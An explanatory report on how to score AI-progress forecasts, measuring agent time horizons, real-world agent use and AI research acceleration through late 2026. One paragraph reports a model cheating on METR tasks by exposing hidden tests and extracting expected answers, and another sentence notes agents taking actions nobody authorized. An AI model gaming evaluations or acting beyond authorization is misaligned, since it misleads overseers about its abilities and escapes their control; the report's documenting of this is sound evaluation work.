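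### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. If the forecaster gives the event probability p, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

`(p − y)²`

A lower score is better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
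|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score they should expect is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and only the first term depends on p, so they do best by stating q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% get the same credit, so it doesn't discourage exaggeration.

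Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. A forecaster who always gives the correct long-run frequency b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a set with equal numbers of both. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses averages 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but averages 0.15 on the coin tosses does better overall, at about 0.1. In AI forecasting, the rare events may be the ones that matter most. Paleka and colleagues recommend also computing the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors far more heavily. If an event happens, lowering its stated probability from 10% to 1% raises the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98,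 but doubles the logarithmic penalty.

A baseline makes a forecaster's score easier to interpret. If a forecaster averages 0.15 on questions where trend extrapolation averages 0.20, the forecaster's error is a quarter lower than the baseline's. The comparison is fair because both answered the same questions.

One resolved milestone provides almost no evidence about calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives useful agents by 2026 a 70% chance, and the agents arrive. A forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time is only 1.4 times as likely to get this result as one whose 70% predictions come true half the time.

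Ten resolved milestones would still be a small sample. A well-calibrated forecaster who made ten independent forecasts at 70% would get between five and nine right about 92% of the time. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts each had only a 50% chance of coming true would land in that range about 62% of the time. Milestones in a staged forecast are also correlated, because faster progress brings them all forward, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

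Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one of them will. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast looks worse calibrated on this one election but gives far more information.

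### What early stages say about later ones

A forecast for 2030 can't be given a Brier score in 2026, but earlier events can still change how likely it looks. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly those events favor one view over another. It is the probability of the events if the first view is right, divided by their probability if the second is right.

`new odds = old odds × (probability under fast view ÷ probability under slow view)`

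Suppose the probability of useful agents by the end of 2026 was 0.8 under a fast view of AI progress and 0.3 under a slow one. If such agents arrive by then, the odds in favor of the fast view should rise by a factor of about 2.7. A reader who began with even odds between the two views should move to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%, for the fast view. One who began at 10% should move only to about 23%, so the two readers can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree.

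The two probabilities have to be stated before the event, or each side will say afterward that it expected the result. Because Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, Redwood Research built a timeline for it by compressing the AI 2027 scenario to 60% of its length. On this timeline, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, nearly 3 times by June and 5 times by September. The Redwood analyst's own forecast was about 1.75 times by the end of the year. A reader could therefore expect to tell the two views apart by the middle of 2026. But Anthropic had not endorsed the timeline, so a miss might mean only that Redwood Research had reconstructed Anthropic's view badly.

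The analyst also said in advance how the evidence would change the forecast. If June 2026 looked like the fast timeline, the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Even after a very fast half-year, the prediction would still be unlikely to come true.

Much of the evidence people argue about has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 participants, half worried about AI and half skeptical. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The participants spent eight weeks looking for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best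 cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes.

The groups were arguing about catastrophe, which depends on much more than how soon AI arrives, so the 5% doesn't carry over directly to capability milestones. Choosing questions carefully can also help. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed experts to find informative questions about AI risk. One of the resulting questions, which resolves in 2030, was nine times as informative as comparable questions from forecasting platforms. A good staged forecast would have intermediate milestones chosen in the same way, at steps where people who expect fast progress disagree with those who expect slow progress.

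### Multiplying the stages

The probability of reaching the last stage is the product of the probabilities of the steps, where each assumes that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives useful agents a 0.9 chance by their deadline, automated coding a 0.6 chance if the agents arrive, and self-improving systems a 0.5 chance if automated coding arrives too. The chance of all three is

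`0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27`

A forecaster can thus think every step at least as likely as not and still give the last one only a 27% chance.

The same calculation shows that some early successes prove little. The arrival of agents raises the chance of the last stage only from 27% to 30%, because the forecaster already expected them. Automated coding would raise it to 50%. The failure of an early stage can change the forecast much more than its success. If self-improving systems require useful agents, and agents arrive several years late, the chance of reaching the last stage by its own deadline may fall close to zero.

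A grader who works from published forecasts has to check whether each probability already includes the earlier steps. In this example, the overall chance of automated coding is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and the overall chance of self-improving systems is 27%. Multiplying 90%, 54% and 27% is an easy mistake, and it gives about 13%, half the right answer, because it counts the risk of failure at the early stages several times.

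If automated coding never arrives, the forecaster's conditional probability of 50% for self-improvement after automated coding gets no score, because its condition was never met. The unconditional 27% still gets a score once its deadline passes.

### How graders go wrong

A grader should decide which forecasts to score before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every dated claim in one document, and then score all of them. Choosing forecasts by their outcomes is an old mistake. Open Philanthropy observed that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotes, with believers listing old predictions that look prescient and skeptics listing famous failures.

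Choosing the best forecaster after the fact can also reward luck. Paleka and colleagues consider someone forecasting American politics for 2025 before the 2024 election. Averaging over both possible winners is honest, but assuming one winner throughout gives a better chance of ranking first, because a correct guess improves dozens of answers. In staged forecasts, many answers depend in the same way on the pace of AI progress. If fifty people publish scenarios with different speeds, the one who looks best in 2026 may have known something or may have guessed the right speed by luck.

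Graders also get misleading results when they score only the events that have happened. A milestone predicted "by 2030" can come true in 2026 but usually cannot fail until 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 milestones a 30% chance each, and ten happen by the end of 2026. Scoring those ten alone gives a poor average Brier score of 0.49 and makes the forecaster look much too cautious. If another twenty happen by 2030, the forecasts will have been perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.21 across all 100. Paleka and colleagues found this fault in published tests of AI forecasters, where at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in a way that revealed the answer. They recommend using only questions for which the grader could already verify every possible answer.

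People can also redefine a milestone after the forecast. In 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his time-horizon threshold for the Automated Coder. That was a reasonable change of view, but applying the new threshold to his older forecasts would turn some misses into hits. Critics can do the reverse by raising the standard for an "agent" each time a system meets it. Graders should judge each forecast by its original definition and treat a prediction that uses a new definition as a new forecast.

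Benchmarks can make a forecast hard to grade even when its wording stays the same. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to be hard when it appeared in 2020, and GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, close to the human experts' 90%, and Sarma and colleagues report that later models scored so similarly that the test could hardly distinguish them. GPT-4 could also guess a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data.

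A forecast of a 90% score on such a test can still come true as written, but the result is weaker evidence for later stages. In the earlier example, if memorized answers raise the probability of the evidence under the slow view from 0.3 to 0.6, the reader who started at even odds should move only to 57% for the fast view, instead of 73%.

If a forecast assumes that no government will slow AI development, a policy that does slow it can void the forecast. Forecasters should specify in advance what counts as a slowdown, including whether a company's own decision to pause does, because after a miss they can nearly always find some rule or delay to blame.

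Forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips, which the industry adopted as a planning target because firms feared falling behind it. A prediction of fast AI progress can similarly attract money and staff. If such a prediction comes true, it still scores as correct, but it is harder to tell how much the forecaster understood about the technology.

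### Whether the public record can support a date

Scoring relies on the measurements behind a forecast meaning the same thing from year to year. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from a database of dated model releases, test results, corrections and field experiments. The database covered 62 AI systems and 144 events up to 12 August 2026, but Costa concluded that he could not derive a forecast from it without strong extra assumptions, so he audited the evidence instead.

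Costa wanted to relate the computing power used in training to METR's 50% time horizon, but the first obstacle was that few systems had both figures. He had training compute for 43 of the systems and horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Companies that keep their models closed mostly don't publish their training compute, and none of the closed models from 2026 in his sample had an estimate. METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The gaps therefore follow company policy and are not random, so a curve fitted to the seven systems would be a poor guide to the rest.

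Benchmarks also changed scale between versions. For seven systems that METR measured on both its old and new task sets, Costa found that each doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Adjusting for this would shorten the old set's 165-day doubling time to about 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found with the new set. Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from the change of tasks, though seven systems are too few to be sure.

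His comparison of MMLU with a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, was less conclusive. He had scores on both tests for only six systems, and whether MMLU-Pro seemed merely harder or differently scaled depended on how he transformed the scores. With six systems, he could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, so anyone revising a benchmark would have to plan for that testing.

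Most of the evidence also came from one source, METR's current time-horizon program, which supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the database. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications. Results from one program share tasks and methods, so they can share errors. A reader who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would become far too confident. But the count probably overstates the concentration, because METR's 26 systems each have a 50% and an 80% horizon, which would account for exactly 52 entries. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share from 73% to about 58%.

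The audit has other limits. It is a preprint by one author, who chose the systems partly for the analysis he had hoped to run, so its percentages describe only his sample. His comparison of METR's versions treats the old measurements as exact, and he could not see companies' private data. The missing training figures matter only to forecasts that use them. METR's trend needs just a release date and a time horizon, but the AI Futures Model relies on effective compute, so the gaps affect it much more. Costa asks forecasters to publish the benchmark version, the exact model and tools, the gaps in the data and the overlap among their sources, and to decide in advance how they will test the forecast. He does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

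In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues had identified a more basic gap, which is that nobody has a record of predicting AGI because it has not arrived. The nearest substitute is a record on shorter questions, but a forecaster who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. AI researchers know the technology but mostly have no training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about the technology. There is no evidence yet on how much weight each group's forecasts should get.

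The review also found that the field has few independent models and that its tests are not always independent of the companies they measure. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Even a forecaster who predicted that score exactly might not have known how much of it reflected mathematical ability.

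## What agents could do, and how they were used, by late 2026

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI systems in March 2025 could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. They almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but rarely at tasks that take more than four hours. Predicting useful agents by 2026 meant predicting that this would change within about 21 months.

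Test results alone can't settle whether the forecast of agents by 2026 came true. An agent might complete a week's worth of programming in half of its attempts and still save nobody any work, if checking which attempts succeeded takes too long. Even an agent that does save work has no effect in an office that hasn't started using it. Capability, reliability, use and economic effect therefore need separate evidence, and there is much more for the first two.

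### From one hour to about a week

METR's time horizons are the best record of what agents could do in tests. The table gives 50% horizons for leading models and the month METR added each one to its public tracker. The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 table, so they predate the correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder.

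| Model | Added to METR's tracker | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
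| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew at least about sixteenfold, or four doublings, in 13 months, but the uncertainty intervals also widened. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is more than twelve times the bottom. At one doubling every four months, that range covers over a year of progress, so this one measurement could not show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

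The main cause is a shortage of hard tasks. When a model solves most of the long tasks, its fitted success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, only 31 took people eight hours or more and only five took 16 hours or more, and METR gives the maximum as 30 hours. A different result on one of those five tasks changes the group's success rate by 20 percentage points. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

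The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much such uncertainty matters. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

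The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but the estimate would be wrong if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. Their fast times would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are, so the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

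Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a different assumption. METR's curve is based on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take people. Fithian estimated the relation without that assumption, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so part of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range. The growth in the table was all above that range, because every model in it already had a horizon of more than 30 minutes.

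Cheating made some newer models even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code in its trial submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Counting these runs as successes overstates the model's ability, but counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR found that the estimated horizon depended heavily on this choice. OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication.

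*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates.

If the work week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is two and a half times the 16 hours that Redwood Research had projected for the end of 2026 by extending METR's trend. It also matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, whose median was 24 hours. These comparisons are rough, because METR's previous change of tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But they suggest that agents improved at this kind of task faster in 2026 than careful forecasters had expected.

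### Work that software can't grade

METR built its original suite from self-contained tasks that software can grade, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other fields, including computer use and self-driving, using less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a work-week horizon in programming implies very little about how long a task an agent could do in a field such as event planning.

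The November update included some open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR had too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models were improving at them.

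One likely reason for the difference is how companies train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. This works best when a program can check each attempt quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, which gave models no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little data to rule it out. Both findings are reasons not to extend METR's trend to jobs where a person has to judge the result.

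### Computer use and office work

Office agents have to operate ordinary programs as well as write code. The OSWorld benchmark tests this by giving an agent tasks to do in the programs on a computer desktop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the times come from simulations.

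A score of 72.6% means that an agent finished almost three-quarters of its jobs if the test gives no credit for unfinished work. If the test gives partial credit, an agent that completes nine of the ten steps in every job can score 90% without finishing any job. Its work would be of little use to an employer if the missing step were sending the invoice.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes results from both partial-credit and strict scoring. On the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. However, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. A much stricter test of legal assignments gives zero for any material factual error, such as an invented citation.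 OpenAI says Astra passed that test more than twice as often as Fable, though Astra's pass rate could still be low.

The most informative of these results comes from AA-AnalystAgent, a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt must therefore have been between 62.5% and about 91%. The upper figure assumes that every question was equally difficult for Astra (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), and any variation in difficulty would make the rate lower. An analyst who asked once would usually get the right answer, but Astra got at least one attempt wrong on more than a third of the questions.

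### Reliability and the cost of checking

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how much capability a user gives up for better reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them implies a β of about 0.8 in METR's formula, and extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. This figure is therefore only illustrative, but it shows why a model that can do hours of work may still be unsafe to leave alone with a payment system.

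The 80% horizon has grown quickly too. Naam reads it as about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, though METR used different task sets for the two models. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A regular user can learn which tasks an agent reliably completes and delegate only those, which makes the agent more useful than its average success rate suggests.

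The value of delegation also depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c hours. If the person redoes failed work from scratch, delegation takes them c + (1 − p)T hours on average. It saves time only if

`c < p · T`

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task, using it saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than two and a half hours. It saves an average of an hour and a half if the check takes one hour, and loses half an hour if the check takes three. This calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions and the harm from errors that the check misses.

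When a program can do the checking, c falls almost to zero. The agent can also run the check itself, find its mistakes and try again, which raises p. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an analyst gave agents two software projects that would take a person between three and 30 years. The agents wrote tests, improved their code against them, and completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. The analyst spent one or two hours writing instructions and sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going. The code was of low quality, and the agents often chose poorly what to work on next, but repeated testing kept these mistakes from ruining the projects.

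From this and similar demonstrations, the analyst estimated that by March 2026 the 50% horizon was between one month and several years on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, while the analyst had earlier expected about four times. The horizon at higher reliability remained much shorter. For the end of 2026, the analyst expected a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. These figures are one person's estimates, based partly on trials with undisclosed tasks, so they are weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

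Estimates for ordinary work inside AI companies are far lower. The same analyst put the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at a half or a third of METR's figure. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. So estimates for the agents of 2026 range from minutes to years, depending on the type of work and the success rate required.

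### Agents in real work

An agent's work can pass a test and still be unacceptable to the people who have to use it. SWE-bench gives a model problems that users reported in open-source software and runs automatic tests on its repairs. Maintainers, who decide what goes into each project, rejected half of the repairs that had passed because of poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 70% of the problems would produce repairs acceptable to maintainers for only about 35%.

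Trials that time people at their own jobs come closer to measuring economic value. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by about 20%.

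The result was real but narrow, because these developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average and needed little help finding their way around the code. METR's time horizons are based on how long a skilled newcomer would take, which is an easier standard to match. Naam cites estimates that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as that newcomer, so a task that METR counts as a week's work could take an insider as little as four hours. This helps explain how agents could pass hour-long tests in 2025 without speeding up the people who knew the work best.

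Kokotajlo took his lower bound for coding uplift from METR's follow-up trial, which used later tools. The speedup was about 1.2x for developers who returned from the first trial and 1.04x for new recruits, and both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought these figures were too low because many developers held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. The follow-up is therefore poor evidence about the size of the speedup, but the developers' unwillingness is a sign of how much they had come to rely on the tools. Both trials predate the strongest models of 2026.

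More recent accounts are enthusiastic but less rigorous. For *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), writers at the newsletter Latent.Space used more than 20 billion tokens (units of text) in early testing. They concluded that Astra was a fully capable AI engineer, able to train models, label data, and deploy and debug whole systems, for less than $6 an hour. At that price, the main expense is likely to be paying someone to check the work. The writers had no comparison group, though, and METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

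Anthropic's revenue growth shows that customers were paying for agents. OpenAI's own researchers were exceptionally heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Spending shows that people find agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce. A company can also produce much more code without selling more software if customers don't want the extra features.

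### The two readings of "agents by 2026"

On the weak reading, the prediction was that some agents in real use would complete useful multi-step tasks with little human direction. This had come true by late 2026. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. OpenAI was assessing its own products, but even half that rate would satisfy the weak reading. The estimate was already 23% in March, so the prediction probably came true well before its end-of-year deadline. Agents being tested in 2026 also took actions that nobody had authorized, which is further evidence of their autonomy.

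The strong reading, that agents would do most of the work in computer-based occupations, is much harder to meet. OpenAI should be one of the easiest places for it to come true, because it has some of the best agents and a technically expert staff, and its researchers use agents heavily. Even there, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI described people as central to the work.

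AI research may be harder than most office work, and agents may well do better on particular routine tasks, such as filling in forms or updating customer records. But METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that a program can't score, and its agents have done worse under these conditions. Employers would also have to reorganize whole occupations around agents that still need checking. The strong reading was therefore almost certainly false in late 2026. Software development came closest to being an exception, because programmers can test so much of their work automatically, but even there people often had to decide what was worth building and whether the code was good enough to keep.

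## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

An AI company could have agents write nearly all its code and still improve its models no faster than before. Evidence that AI can write code is only weak evidence that it can complete research tasks. The same is true of the step from completing research tasks to speeding up overall progress, and of the step from there to driving progress that keeps accelerating.

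Companies publish many figures on code and a growing number on research tasks. There is much less evidence on the overall pace of progress, and the most detailed comes from inside Anthropic, which kept most of it from the public.

### Why a large uplift can produce a small acceleration

Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a company's researchers and engineers get done. Research also needs chips to run experiments on, and faster workers don't add any. A common economic formula for work that needs both labor and equipment gives

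`research speed = U^a`

Here U is the labor uplift, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when research depends more on labor. The formula assumes a fixed supply of chips for experiments. If a is 0.5, a labor uplift of 4x only doubles the speed of research.

The effect on the models is smaller still, because they also improve as companies train them with more computing power each year, and faster researchers don't speed up that part. If half of normal progress comes from added computing power and half from research, the overall pace is the average of 1 (the normal pace) and the research speed.

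| Labor uplift | Research speed (a = 0.5) | Overall pace (a = 0.5) | Research speed (a = 0.3) | Overall pace (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.0x | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x | 2.1x | 1.6x |

An overall pace of 1.7x would need a labor uplift of about 6x if a is 0.5 and about 19x if a is 0.3. This supports Lifland and colleagues' view that accelerating overall progress 1.7x is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

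These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable measurement of a. The formula may also overestimate the speedup at high uplifts because it sets no upper limit. Once the chips are in constant use, more labor helps only if it leads to better experiments or ways to run them with less compute.

### Code and research tasks inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a note on the same figure, METR argued that the uplift to Anthropic's researchers was plausibly still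 more than 2x.

The 80% share is even weaker evidence about speed. If Claude typed the same code that engineers would have written, and they spent as long directing and reviewing it as they would have spent writing it, the share would be high but the uplift would be 1x, meaning no speedup.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure responsibility for the work rather than its volume. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is the fourth level on Anthropic's automation scale, and people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness because a model may misjudge how much of a project another copy of itself directed. A constant bias would distort the level more than the growth. Even if the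 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that research went 26% faster, because Claude may mostly lead work that was not delaying research.

OpenAI measured how often its agents completed tasks, and their success rates rose sharply between March and October 2026. Success depended as much on the kind of task as on its length. OpenAI's November report put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

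Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. If researchers stopped giving agents the jobs they usually failed, the success rate would rise without any change in the models. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder jobs, which could lower the success rate.

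Agents contributed much less to the ideas behind new models. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas for two recent models had come from. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the central ideas for both models. This is a small set of recollections, but it concerns research taste, which the AI Futures Project treats as the last thing AI needs before it can replace researchers.

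OpenAI's staff value the agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, respondents said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of their team's staff.

Those answers imply a rough upper limit on how much the agents help. Suppose a team with agents and 70% of its chips gets as much done as it would with all its chips and no agents. If losing 30% of the chips reduces output by at most 30%, the agents multiply output by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43. The same reasoning for staff gives a limit of 1/0.6, or 1.67. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, and they may have reasons besides output for wanting to keep colleagues. Still, these limits are far below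 the multiples employees report when asked directly how much faster they work.

In September, OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of research would probably not increase as fast as its usage figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Testing this claim requires measuring how quickly the models improve.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt to measure the speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's scores for released and unreleased models, its records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and staff numbers, and its spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half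 full-time people, and METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8).

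The confidence interval doesn't account for different methods of calculation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another possibility METR raised is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing them could hide some real progress.

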